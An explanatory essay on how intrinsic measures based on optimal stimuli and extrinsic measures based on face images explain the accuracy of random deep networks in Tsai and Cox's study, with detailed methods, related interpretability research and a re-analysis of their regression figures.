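# Intrinsic and extrinsic measures of deep networks, and how well each explains task performance

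## What is being explained, and by which measures

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements, and the number of layers is its depth. Each element takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. In a network for images, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, and the last outputs the numbers used to make a decision, such as which object a photograph shows.

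Networks of the same depth can differ widely in accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 30,000 small networks with the same layers on grey-scale photographs from ten classes, changing settings such as the learning rate and the spread of the starting weights. The best network classified 56% of new photographs correctly, while many stayed near 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained 200 networks with identical layouts and training images. These networks differed only in starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate, yet some classified new images much more accurately than others.

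In *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, Tsai and Cox (2015) asked which properties of a network account for such differences. They studied networks with random, untrained weights on a face-matching task, in which the network must tell whether two photographs show the same person. They examined how the network's elements respond to images, using concepts largely from neuroscience.

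### Units, tuning and the optimal stimulus

A unit is one artificial neuron or, in a convolutional network, one feature map, which is the grid of outputs from applying the same small filter at every position of the image. The unit's tuning is the way its response varies with the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station. Their classic example is Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of the cat, where many neurons fire most for an edge at one orientation and less as the edge turns away from it. The firing rate plotted against orientation forms a bell-shaped curve. A neuron with a flat curve would carry no information about orientation.

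A curve can describe a unit's responses when the stimulus varies in one respect, but images vary in hundreds. A unit in the deeper networks that Tsai and Cox built receives a patch of 21 by 21 pixels, or 441 numbers. Testing every possible patch, with only ten brightness levels per pixel, would take 10 to the power of 441 images. Neurophysiologists faced the same problem long ago and often settled for finding the stimulus that drives a neuron most strongly. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) calls this optimal stimulus an intuitive first description when there is no quantitative model of the neuron. Many neurons respond more as contrast rises, so a search for the best pattern normally holds the energy of the stimulus (the sum of its squared pixel values) constant.

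DiMattina and Zhang also note three limits of the idea. The response may have a ridge instead of a peak, so that a continuum of stimuli is equally good. A stimulus may be the best along one dimension and the worst along another. An experimenter who has found a peak cannot prove that no higher one exists.

Network researchers adopted the method. Zorzi, Testolin and Stoianov (2013), in *Modeling language and cognition with deep unsupervised learning*, treat the search for a unit's preferred input as the counterpart of single-cell recording, and explain how an optimisation algorithm can carry it out when researchers don't know what kind of input to try. They cite a very large network, trained on millions of unlabelled images, in which such a search produced prototypical faces. Results like this caught on, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suspect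 that part of their appeal is psychological, because people can easily look at an image but can't visualise a system with thousands of dimensions.

A unit's optimal stimulus produces its strongest response but doesn't show how the response changes as the stimulus changes. Invariance is the unit's tolerance of changes that barely affect its response, and selectivity is its sensitivity to other changes, no larger, that sharply reduce it. Tsai and Cox illustrate both with a unit whose optimal stimulus is a small patch of stripes at 45 degrees. Sliding the stripes sideways hardly affects the response, but rotating them eliminates it. To describe a unit whose behavior isn't already understood, they move away from the optimal stimulus in fixed steps. At each step, they search for the stimulus that keeps the response highest (the invariance path) and the one that makes it lowest (the selectivity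 path). "Selectivity" can also mean a unit's preference for one class of image over the rest, which is usually called class selectivity.

### Population responses and the linear readout

The response of a single unit is rarely enough to identify a stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the example of an orientation-tuned neuron that responds equally to two edges, one tilted slightly to the left of its preferred orientation and the other equally far to the right. Nobody could tell the edges apart from this neuron's response alone, but they could by adding the response of a second neuron with a different preference. The population response is the list of responses that many units give to one stimulus, and one can think of it as a point in a space with one axis per unit.

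A linear readout turns this list into a decision by multiplying each response by a weight, adding up the products and comparing the sum with a threshold. It learns its weights from labelled examples while the network beneath it stays fixed. Zorzi and colleagues treat the readout's accuracy as a coarse measure of how explicitly a layer encodes the features a task needs, and they warn that the measure depends on the task. They trained a network with two hidden layers on images of 1,180 four-letter words and then blacked out random pixels. Readouts from both layers could still identify individual letters, but only readouts from the deeper layer could identify whole words.

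In Tsai and Cox's networks, only the readout was trained, so "performance" means how well a linear readout can match faces from the responses of units with random weights. The same networks could rank differently on another task.

### R² and rank correlation

How well measures explain performance is usually scored by R², the share of variance explained. R² compares a predictor that uses measures of each network with a baseline that guesses the collection's average accuracy for every network. The average is the best constant guess, and its mean squared error is the variance of performance. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's mean squared error to the baseline's. A perfect predictor scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

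As a hypothetical example, if the constant guess typically misses by 4 percentage points, a predictor with an R² of 0.34 typically misses by about 3.2 points, and one with an R² of 0.71 by about 2.2. An R² of 0.34 is therefore a modest improvement over the constant guess, which uses no information about the individual network.

R² describes differences within one collection of networks, so the same measure can explain much in a varied collection and little in a uniform one. When an ordinary linear regression is scored on the same networks it was fitted to, adding a measure never lowers R², even if that measure is pure noise. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their predictors on thousands of held-out networks.

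Rank correlation compares how two lists order the networks and ignores the size of the differences. Kendall's version is the share of network pairs that the two lists order alike minus the share they order oppositely. Spearman's version, which Tsai and Cox use, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, with values around 0 for unrelated lists. A predictor can do badly on R² and well on rank correlation. Unterthiner and colleagues fitted one on their networks for grey-scale photographs, none of which exceeded 56% accuracy, and applied it to networks for handwritten digits, most of which exceeded 60%. Its predictions were on the wrong scale, but Kendall's coefficient was still 0.68.

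Neither number shows that a measure affects accuracy. A measure may track accuracy across networks because both depend on a third factor, such as filter size.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic properties

Tsai and Cox divide their measures by the stimuli used. Intrinsic properties are "measures based on optimal stimuli". To obtain them, the experimenter searches for the stimulus that drives a unit most, then describes that stimulus and its surroundings. Extrinsic properties are "measures based on task-related stimuli", which in their study were patches cut from the face photographs. Intrinsic properties explained 34% of the variance in face-matching performance, extrinsic properties explained 71%, and the two together explained 73%.

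Intrinsic and extrinsic measures are not completely separate. Tsai and Cox fixed the energy of their stimuli at the average energy of the task images, so even the intrinsic measures depend on one number taken from the faces. Explanation power measures how closely the face patches resemble a unit's optimal stimulus. It therefore depends on both kinds of stimulus, though Tsai and Cox count it as extrinsic.

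A third kind of stimulus is patterns generated from a few parameters, such as gratings and moving bars. Experimenters choose them for convenience, so they are neither what the unit responds to most nor, unless the task involves gratings, what the network must deal with. Much of what neuroscientists know about tuning comes from such patterns, and Tsai and Cox object that the choice of pattern can bias the findings. A search inside a parametric family has the same limitation, since it can only find the best member of that family. There is still a strong practical case for these searches. *A software platform for real-time and adaptive neuroscience experiments* describes one in live zebrafish larvae, with moving patterns shown separately to each eye. Twenty-four directions per eye make 576 combinations, and showing each one three times would take close to ten hours for a single plane of the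 brain.

"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" also have other uses. "Intrinsic dimension" is the number of independent directions in which a set of data varies, and is unrelated to optimal stimuli. In language processing, an intrinsic evaluation scores a component, such as a set of word vectors, on a separate test, while an extrinsic evaluation scores it by how well a larger task is performed using it. "Extrinsic" there refers to task performance itself, not to a property meant to explain it.

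### Which stimuli, and units or populations

Whether a measure is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on the stimuli. A measure can also be unit-level or population-level. A unit-level measure describes each unit separately, and the investigator averages the results to get one number per network. A population-level measure describes the units of a layer jointly. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of measure.

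| | Measured without task images | Measured with task images |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit level** | Spectral complexity of the optimal stimulus (Tsai and Cox) | Class selectivity index (Morcos and colleagues) |
| **Population level** | Statistics of the weights (Unterthiner and colleagues) | Encoding specificity (Tsai and Cox) |

Spectral complexity reflects how many spatial frequencies it takes to compose a unit's optimal stimulus. Plain stripes score low and an intricate texture scores high. The class selectivity index uses the test images to compare a unit's average response to its preferred class with its average response to all the others. It is 0 when the unit responds equally to every class and 1 when it responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues adapted the index from neuroscience and point out as a weakness that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

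Encoding specificity is the visual similarity between a face patch and another image that produces the same population response in the network. A search starting from random images finds the second image. If very different images produce the same response, the network has confounded them.

The weight statistics differ from the other measures in the table. Unterthiner and colleagues took the mean, the variance and five percentiles of the weights in each layer, and did the same for the biases (the constants that units add to their inputs). These numbers pool a whole layer and need no stimulus, so they are not intrinsic in Tsai and Cox's sense, even though they require no task images. The task still comes in indirectly, because the predictor learns how the statistics relate to accuracy from thousands of networks of known accuracy. The approach has since grown into a field, which *A Survey of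 Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes as treating weights as data. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) extends the approach to predicting a network's accuracy later in training. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) cautions that most evaluations use networks far smaller than those in practical use.

Tsai and Cox have no measure in the lower left cell because, as they note, the idea of an optimal stimulus does not extend straightforwardly to a population, in which each unit has a different optimal stimulus. All four of their intrinsic properties are therefore unit-level averages. Six of their seven extrinsic measures describe the population, and the exception is explanation power. The famous comparison is between the upper left and lower right cells of the table, so it changes both the stimuli and the level.

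A low score for the intrinsic unit properties can then come from the stimuli or from the averaging. The images that activate a unit most may be very different from any face, and its responses to them may be a poor guide to its responses to faces. Tsai and Cox found that none of their face patches was highly similar to any optimal stimulus. Averaging can also hide differences between units. A layer of thirty-two identical units could have the same average spectral complexity as a layer of thirty-two units that prefer the same stripes at different angles, even though the first gives the readout only one distinct number and the second gives it thirty-two. The average discards this difference whichever stimuli are used.

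Tsai and Cox favour the explanation based on stimuli. They suggest that circuits may adjust their tuning to the task, in which case intrinsic properties "may not mean much". But when describing their methods, they also remark that characterising populations usually matters more for task performance than characterising units. If so, we would expect the same gap without any appeal to the stimuli. Separating the two explanations requires varying one dimension of the table at a time, for instance by tracing a single unit's invariance path from a face patch as well as from its optimal stimulus.

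## How the two kinds of measure are computed

Tsai and Cox obtained all their measures, intrinsic and extrinsic, with one search procedure that uses only a network's responses to stimuli. Most searches for optimal stimuli in artificial networks follow the gradients, which show how each pixel should change to raise a unit's response. Tsai and Cox instead treated the network as a black box because they wanted a method that would also work on biological neurons, where an experimenter can only record the output.

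### Finding the optimal stimulus

A stimulus x is a list of N pixel values, where N is 121 for units in the one-level networks and 441 for units in the two-level networks. Each level is one round of filtering, nonlinearity, pooling and normalisation. The stimulus is a vector in N-dimensional space, and its length, ‖x‖, is the square root of its energy. Stimuli of equal energy therefore lie on a sphere, and the formulas below set its radius to 1.

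On the sphere, the distance between two stimuli is the angle δ between their arrows. Their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching pixels, equals cos δ. It is 1 for identical stimuli and 0 for stimuli at a right angle.

To look for the optimal stimulus x̂, where the unit's response f(x) is highest, Tsai and Cox use CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. As Hansen explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), this algorithm repeats four steps:

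1. Draw a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped cloud of points, x = m + σ·N(0, C). Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and the covariance matrix C determines its shape.
2. Measure the response to each candidate and rank the candidates.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better candidates, often the top half, with the most weight on the best.
4. Stretch the cloud along the directions in which the successful candidates lay, and adjust its size in the light of recent steps.

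The cloud of candidates starts out round and gradually adapts its shape to how the unit's response varies around it. Tsai and Cox rescale every candidate to length 1 before showing it to the network, so the algorithm can ignore the energy constraint. To save time, they generate 1,000 noise patterns with different mixes of coarse and fine detail and start from the one that drives the unit most. A search can use up to 100N evaluations, or 44,100 for a unit in a two-level network, but ends early if the cloud shrinks below a set size. They run each search twice from different starting points and keep the better result.

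### Walking away from the optimum

The next searches are restricted to stimuli at fixed angles from x̂, from 0.1π to 0.5π in steps of 0.1π (18 to 90 degrees). The stimuli x⁺ with the highest response at each angle form the invariance path, and the stimuli x⁻ with the lowest response at each angle form the selectivity path.

To keep a candidate at the required angle δ from x̂, Tsai and Cox remove its component along x̂, rescale the remainder to length sin δ, and add cos δ times x̂. Each search starts from the result at the previous angle, which keeps the path continuous, and uses at most 20N evaluations. They stop at a right angle because the stimuli beyond it are negatives of those already covered.

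Tsai and Cox measure invariance and selectivity relative to a linear unit. A linear unit's response is the inner product of the stimulus with a fixed list of weights, so its optimal stimulus has the same pattern as the weights. At an angle δ from that stimulus, the response is cos δ times its maximum in every direction. The unit's two paths therefore have the same cosine response curve, which Tsai and Cox count as zero invariance and zero selectivity.

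### The four intrinsic measures

Spectral complexity is ‖F(x̂)‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the Fourier components of x̂. The Fourier transform F splits an image into striped patterns of different widths and orientations. Because the energy is fixed, the sum is small when a few components carry all the energy and grows as the energy spreads over more of them. If the energy is 1, a single component of amplitude 1 scores 1, while four components of amplitude ½ score 2. Tsai and Cox refer to the "power spectrum", but the formula only makes sense if it adds up amplitudes, because the total power is the same for every stimulus of equal energy.

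Invariance path potential measures the gap between a unit's invariance curve and the cosine:

(2/π) ∫ |arccos f(x⁺) − δ| dδ, with δ running from 0 to π/2.

The response f must be scaled to equal 1 at the optimum, x̂. *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2016), a shorter workshop paper on the same experiments, makes this scaling explicit by dividing each response by the response to x̂. The arccosine converts a response into the angle at which a linear unit would respond as strongly, so the formula gives the average difference between that angle and the true one. Selectivity path potential uses the same formula with x⁻ in place of x⁺.

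Take a hypothetical unit whose invariance curve is cos(δ/2). At a right angle from its optimum, where a linear unit no longer responds, it still gives 71% of its maximum. The arccosine of cos(δ/2) is δ/2, so the gap at each angle is also δ/2, and its average between 0 and π/2 is π/8, or about 0.39. The 2016 paper omits the division by π/2, which changes the scale:

| Invariance curve | 2015 formula | 2016 formula |
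|---|---|---|
| cos δ (linear unit) | 0 | 0 |
| cos(δ/2) | π/8 ≈ 0.39 | π²/16 ≈ 0.62 |
| 1 at every angle (perfect invariance) | π/4 ≈ 0.79 | π²/8 ≈ 1.23 |

A perfectly invariant unit scores only 0.79 by the 2015 formula. In their figures, Tsai and Cox normalise all four measures again to give theoretical limits of 0 and 1, so the plotted values are not directly comparable with those in the table.

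Because the formula takes an absolute value, it can make an unselective unit appear selective. A unit that responds identically to everything has two flat curves and scores π/4 for selectivity as well as for invariance. This did not visibly distort the results, since the average selectivity curves lay on or below the cosine.

Invariance subspace capacity estimates how many ways there are to leave the optimum without losing the response. Tsai and Cox repeat the search for x⁺ twenty times at 0.1π, make the results the columns of a matrix, and take its nuclear norm, ‖[x⁺₁, …, x⁺₂₀]‖\*, which is the sum of its singular values. Singular values measure how far the columns extend in each independent direction. The score is about 4.5 if all twenty stimuli are identical, and about 10 if their departures from the optimum are all at right angles to one another.

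Tsai and Cox first used the four measures to compare 3,200 units from one-level networks with 3,200 from two-level networks. Selectivity separated the two groups best, with their averages 4.73 standard deviations apart. The gap was 3.67 for capacity, 1.63 for spectral complexity and 0.42 for invariance. The selectivity curve matched the cosine in the one-level networks and fell much faster in the two-level networks. The unit-level measures can therefore detect large differences between networks, but ranking networks of the same depth by accuracy is a harder test.

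### The imaginary neuron

Since a population has no single optimal stimulus, a search needs some other target. One could look for the stimulus that maximises the sum of all responses. Tsai and Cox tried this and found the results much less informative. Instead, they pick a reference image x̃, record the population's response to it, and define an imaginary neuron whose response to any other stimulus is

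exp(−‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖),

where f(x) is now the list of 32 responses and ‖·‖ is the distance between two such lists. The value is 1 when the population responds exactly as it does to the reference, about 0.37 when the lists are a distance of 1 apart, and close to 0 when they are far apart. CMA-ES can climb this landscape just as it climbs the landscape of a real unit.

The reference image is by construction an optimal stimulus of the imaginary neuron, so the paths can start from it without a search. Using a face patch as the reference makes the path measures extrinsic. The invariance path then shows which changes to that face barely affect the population's response, and the selectivity path shows which changes affect it most. Tsai and Cox traced such paths from 16 randomly chosen face patches in each of the 100 two-level networks. They did this only for populations, although they note that the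 same formula works for a single unit.

The cosine baseline does not apply to populations. Tsai and Cox define the population's path potential as the average response of the imaginary neuron along the path, (2/π) ∫ exp(−‖f(x_δ) − f(x̃)‖) dδ. Perfect invariance gives a score of 1. On the selectivity path, a lower score indicates greater selectivity, because a high score means that even the most disruptive changes have little effect. The score also depends on the size of the responses. Doubling every response doubles the distances and lowers the score, though a linear readout could undo the doubling by halving its weights.

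### Explanation power, alignment and encoding specificity

Explanation power compares each unit's optimal stimulus with face patches xᵢ:

(1/n) Σ max(⟨xᵢ, x̂⟩, 0),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and negative values count as zero. Tsai and Cox sampled 10,000 patches from the faces and, for clarity, averaged over only the 100 that matched each optimal stimulus best, which they say did not bias the results. The formula gives the average response that the patches would produce if the unit were linear and could not respond negatively. Real units in a two-level network are far from linear, and the path potentials measure by how much.

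Subspace alignment asks whether the changes along a path resemble the ways in which faces differ. Principal component analysis finds the patterns along which a set of images varies most, and for faces researchers call these patterns eigenfaces. Tsai and Cox express each path stimulus as a mixture of eigenfaces and add up the absolute sizes of the ingredients:

(1/n) Σ ‖V xᵢ‖₁,

where V contains the eigenfaces and the sum runs over n = 20 path stimuli at 0.1π. Low scores mean good alignment. A stimulus that coincides with one eigenface scores 1, and a stimulus spread evenly over 100 of them scores 10. In the networks with the best scores, the paths changed the shape or lighting of the face, and in those with the worst they added noise. The formula doesn't weight the eigenfaces by how much faces vary along them, however, so a change along a rare pattern scores as well as one along a common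 pattern.

Encoding specificity, which the 2016 paper calls invertibility, uses the imaginary-neuron search without any constraint on the angle. Ten runs give ten reconstructions x̂ᵢ of a face patch x̃, and the score is

(1/10) Σ SSIM(x̃, x̂ᵢ).

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images region by region in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The formula does not use identity, so a network that merely copied its input pixels to the output would have an excellent score. Even good reconstructions lacked some fine detail of the originals. Other similarity measures gave similar correlations with accuracy.

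### Local optima and search budgets

A search that has found a peak may have missed a higher one. Hansen doesn't make the global optimum the goal of such a search, because finding it is often neither feasible nor relevant in practice. Tsai and Cox found evidence of missed peaks in their networks. The response along some invariance paths rose above that of the supposed optimum, because the path searches had continued to climb. The path-potential formula fails in these cases, since no angle has a cosine above 1. Tsai and Cox report that the cases were few and made no noticeable difference to their statistics.

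Ending a search too early biases the measures. At a given angle, the highest response found may fall below the true maximum, and the lowest may lie above the true minimum. For units whose curves lie on the expected sides of the cosine, a small budget therefore understates both invariance and selectivity. Capacity may be overstated, because runs that stall in different places look like many invariant directions. Encoding specificity is also affected, because if the search stops before it matches the population response, the reconstruction will look wrong even when the network has confounded nothing. All these scores partly reflect how easy a network is to search, and every network of a given depth had the same budget, however rugged its landscape.

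For one-level networks, Tsai and Cox could partly check the search's result. They rotated the optimal stripes by hand, which is the change such units are usually most sensitive to, and the response fell no faster than it did along the selectivity path the search had found. Two-level units cannot be checked this way, because nobody knows in advance which change should reduce the response most.

A path also depends on how one measures distance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) also uses CMA-ES, but without fixed angles. The method searches for images that differ as much as possible from a unit's optimal image while keeping the unit's response as close as possible to the original. The difference can be in the pixels or in the responses of any earlier layer. In ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs, maximising the difference in pixels mainly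 changed the images' brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture, and maximising it in a late layer changed pose. Tsai and Cox's angle is a pixel distance, so their paths may not capture the tolerance to changes in texture and pose that recognition also requires.

### Whether an optimal stimulus describes its unit

Even if the search finds the true optimum, that optimum may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary images. Several groups have tested this on trained networks, where a synthetic optimal image is usually called a feature visualisation.

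In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can predict a unit's responses. Participants saw reference images that activate one feature map of the network Inception V1 very strongly or very weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activates it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople.

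Optimal stimuli are informative, but less so than a few well-chosen photographs. The design favours photographs as references because the test images were photographs too. This is the right test for explaining accuracy, since a network's accuracy also depends on its responses to photographs. However, the test images came from the extremes of each feature map's range, so the experiment doesn't show how well either kind of reference predicts moderate responses, which make up most of a readout's input.

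The difference between synthetic images and photographs disappeared on a harder task. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a photograph that strongly drives a unit, each with a square patch covered in a different place. Participants had to say which copy drives the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with synthetic references, 66 to 67% with photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no references. Synthetic images therefore gave no measurable advantage over photographs. Their supporters had expected one because synthetic images should isolate the feature that matters, while photographs can't separate features that always occur together, such as a dog's eyes and a dog's face.

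*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports similar psychophysical experiments on a range of models and finds that larger models, larger training sets, and different architectures and training schemes do not make units easier to describe. It also points out that such tests assume single units carry the features. If populations of units carry them, even a perfect picture of the input that most activates each unit could fail to show how the network represents the features.

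In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined networks directly, without human participants. They generated a synthetic optimal image for each of Inception V1's output units, each of which stands for one class. They then compared the activity this image produced in every earlier layer with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic image resembled photographs of its own class about as little as photographs of other classes did, and the similarity rose only in the last third. A synthetic image and a photograph can therefore activate the same output unit through largely different activity in the earlier layers.

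They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its optimal stimuli almost arbitrarily. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units nearly identical optimal images without changing the network's accuracy. They did this by adding filters that are inactive for every natural image and respond only to the much stronger activations that synthetic images produce. Any measure based on those optimal images would change completely while performance stayed the same. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a contrived case, but the example proves that accuracy does not strictly limit where the optima lie.

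Geirhos and colleagues add a mathematical argument. If someone knows which images give a unit's highest and lowest responses, and the size of both responses, then guessing the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no other rule offers a better guarantee for neural networks in general, because some other network always has the same extremes but responds differently to other images. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's response is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

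This is a worst-case result, and the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that actual units are more predictable than that. The result also assumes that each pixel can take any value between fixed limits. The optimum of a linear unit is then an image with every pixel at a limit, which reveals only the signs of the unit's weights. On Tsai and Cox's sphere, the optimum of a linear unit reveals its weights completely, and the difficulty comes from nonlinearity. The two paths capture some of this nonlinearity, but ten extra stimuli around one peak still do not determine the responses to most images.

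More recent work treats ordinary optimal images as unsatisfactory and tries to improve them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) cites both the 2021 experiment and the findings of Geirhos and colleagues as reasons to doubt synthetic images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) observe that maximising a unit's response tends to produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant features, especially in modern architectures. They instead generate an image that produces the same statistical distribution of activity in earlier layers as real images do. For an output unit, the real images are photographs of its class, and for an inner unit they are the training patches that activate it most. According to their tests, which include a user study, people find the resulting images easier to understand.

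Picking from a large collection the photographs that activate a unit most strongly also has drawbacks. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the computation needed to run every unit on so many images, the risk that the collection lacks the informative ones, and the difficulty of telling which part of a photograph matters.

These experiments all used trained networks and mostly natural photographs, so they don't show how misleading the optimal stimuli of Tsai and Cox's random networks are. Both repairs make a unit's preferred image more realistic by drawing on real images. Görgün and colleagues use photographs from the training set, while Tausani and colleagues search through the settings of an image generator that another group had trained on naturalistic pictures. When the real images come from the task itself, as they do in *VITAL*, a measure based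 on the resulting image is no longer intrinsic.

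## The regression on 100 random networks

Tsai and Cox needed many networks that differed in accuracy, so they used networks with random filters, which are quick to make because only the readout needs training. They generated 100 networks with one level and 100 with two, following a procedure that Pinto and Cox had used in *Beyond Simple Features* (2011) to search for good face-recognition systems. The 34% and 71% figures are for the two-level networks only.

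### The networks and their task

All 200 networks ended in 32 units, and all networks of the same depth received patches of the same size. Within those limits, Tsai and Cox (2016) drew each design at random. Filters and pooling regions could be 3, 5, 7 or 9 positions wide. Pooling, which summarises neighbouring responses as one number, could use averaging, squaring or something close to taking the maximum. A two-level network could have 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters in its first level. Any two networks therefore differed in their random weights, and usually in their architecture.

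The task used 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of people who were not posing for research. Half the pairs show the same person and half show two different people. To describe a photograph, Tsai and Cox slid the network across the whole image and joined the 32 responses from every position into one long list. They refer to Pinto and Cox for the details of the protocol, which combines the two lists of a pair element by element, using operations such as the absolute difference or the product. A linear support vector machine, a readout that leaves the widest possible margin between two kinds of example, then learns to tell matches from mismatches on 5,400 pairs and is tested on the other 600. This is repeated ten times so that each pair is tested once.

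The published histogram of accuracies runs from 66% to 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Trained networks already did much better, and *DeepFace* (2014) reports 97.35% on the same collection for a network trained on four million facial images. The regression therefore covers a range of about 12 percentage points, among networks that all get at least a fifth of the pairs wrong. An accuracy near 72% on 6,000 pairs also has a sampling error of roughly 0.6 points, so no set of measures could explain every difference.

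Pinto and Cox looked at which pairs such systems get wrong. They compared a one-level model, whose filters imitate the first stage of visual cortex, with a three-level model whose filters were random. The two models shared 84% of their false matches and 87% of their misses. On visual inspection, many misses showed one person from different angles, and many false matches showed two people from the same angle or with the same expression. A good representation for this task should therefore make it possible to disregard the angle of the head, so the best single predictor in Tsai and Cox's list is surprising.

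### Correlations of the single measures

That predictor is encoding specificity, which is high when images reconstructed from the population response look like the original face patch. A network scores higher when it preserves all the information in the patch, including the angle of the head. The table gives the rank correlation of each extrinsic measure with accuracy across the 100 two-level networks.

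| Measure | Rank correlation | Its square | "Pearson" figure (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding specificity | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Explanation power | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Selectivity alignment | −0.56 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Invariance alignment | −0.44 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Invariance capacity | −0.39 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Invariance path potential | −0.31 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Selectivity path potential | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
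| All seven combined | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The 2015 paper labels the third column "R²", but the values are squared rank correlations. The 2016 paper confirms this for the combined measures by writing the 71% as the square of 0.84. So the seven measures account for 71% of the variance in the networks' ranks, and they might account for more or less of the variance in the accuracies themselves.

The last column should settle that, but its label is doubtful. Tsai and Cox call these figures Pearson's correlations, which are computed on the raw values. But none of the figures is negative, though five of the rank correlations are. Most are also close to the squares in the previous column, so they are probably squares too. If so, the seven measures explain 69% of the variance in accuracy itself, and using raw values instead of ranks hardly changes the total.

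It does affect the two path potentials, whose figures fall from 0.10 and 0.06 to 0.02. This corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.14 (the square root of 0.02), which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 networks. A few extreme networks or a curved relationship could explain the drop. Neither path potential is reliably related to accuracy on its own. Tsai and Cox attribute this weakness to a lack of contrast, since all the two-level networks were highly invariant and highly selective.

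Low alignment scores indicate good alignment, so the negative correlations mean that networks do better when both the changes they respond to least and those they respond to most resemble real differences between faces. A low selectivity path potential also indicates high selectivity at the population level, so the more selective networks did slightly better and the more invariant ones slightly worse.

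Two-level units have more invariance capacity than one-level units, and two-level networks are more accurate on average. Among the two-level networks, however, those with the highest population invariance capacity tended to be the least accurate. Tsai and Cox explain that in poor networks the searches for invariant changes return noise, and twenty samples of noise look like twenty different directions. The measure therefore seems to reflect different properties in the two comparisons.

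Besides searching for the changes that affect the population most and least, Tsai and Cox also moved away from each face patch in random directions. The population's response along these random walks, reported only in the supplement, had an R² of 0.18 with performance. This was higher than the R² of either path potential, even though those measures required thousands of evaluations per step. They suggest that the response reflects sensitivity to noise. Adding it to the seven measures did not raise the combined R², so they must already have captured the variation in performance that it explains.

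Tsai and Cox take the fact that encoding specificity ranks first as evidence that deep networks behave implicitly like generative models, which can produce images as well as classify them. A more modest explanation is that random networks differ in how much detail they lose. They have not learned which details of a face to keep, and some lose more than others through pooling or because they have few first-level filters. A readout cannot use detail that the network has lost. Encoding specificity would then measure how much detail survives, and the readout would have to learn to disregard the angle of the head. This explanation also fits the correlation, but nobody has tested the two against each other on these networks.

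### The comparison of the two sets

The four intrinsic measures, averaged over each network's top 32 units, explained 34% of the variance in performance. The seven extrinsic measures explained 71%, and all eleven together explained 73%. Tsai and Cox describe the 34% as "significantly lower" but report no test of the difference.

The three published figures are enough for the rough calculations below, which are not Tsai and Cox's. These calculations treat the figures as ordinary R² values from least-squares regressions on 100 networks.

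The variance explained divides into parts as follows:

- The extrinsic measures alone account for 0.73 − 0.34 = 0.39.
- The intrinsic measures alone account for 0.73 − 0.71 = 0.02.
- Either set can account for another 0.34 + 0.71 − 0.73 = 0.32.
- The remaining 0.27 is unexplained.

The extrinsic measures could predict nearly everything that the intrinsic measures could, but the intrinsic measures were still useful on their own. Together, the intrinsic measures correlate with performance at about 0.58 (the square root of 0.34), which is close to the correlation for the second-best extrinsic measure. Someone without any face images could have used them to make a rough but useful ranking of the networks.

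Seven predictors have an advantage over four even if the extra ones are noise. With 100 networks, four columns of random numbers would explain about 4% of the variance on average, and seven would explain about 7%. Adjusted R² corrects for this advantage. Stein's formula estimates how well the fitted equation would predict task performance in new networks of the same kind.

| Measures | Number | R² | Adjusted R² | Estimate for new networks |
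|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Extrinsic | 7 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| All | 11 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The gap hardly changes. Adding the intrinsic measures to the extrinsic ones would probably not improve predictions for new networks and might make them slightly worse.

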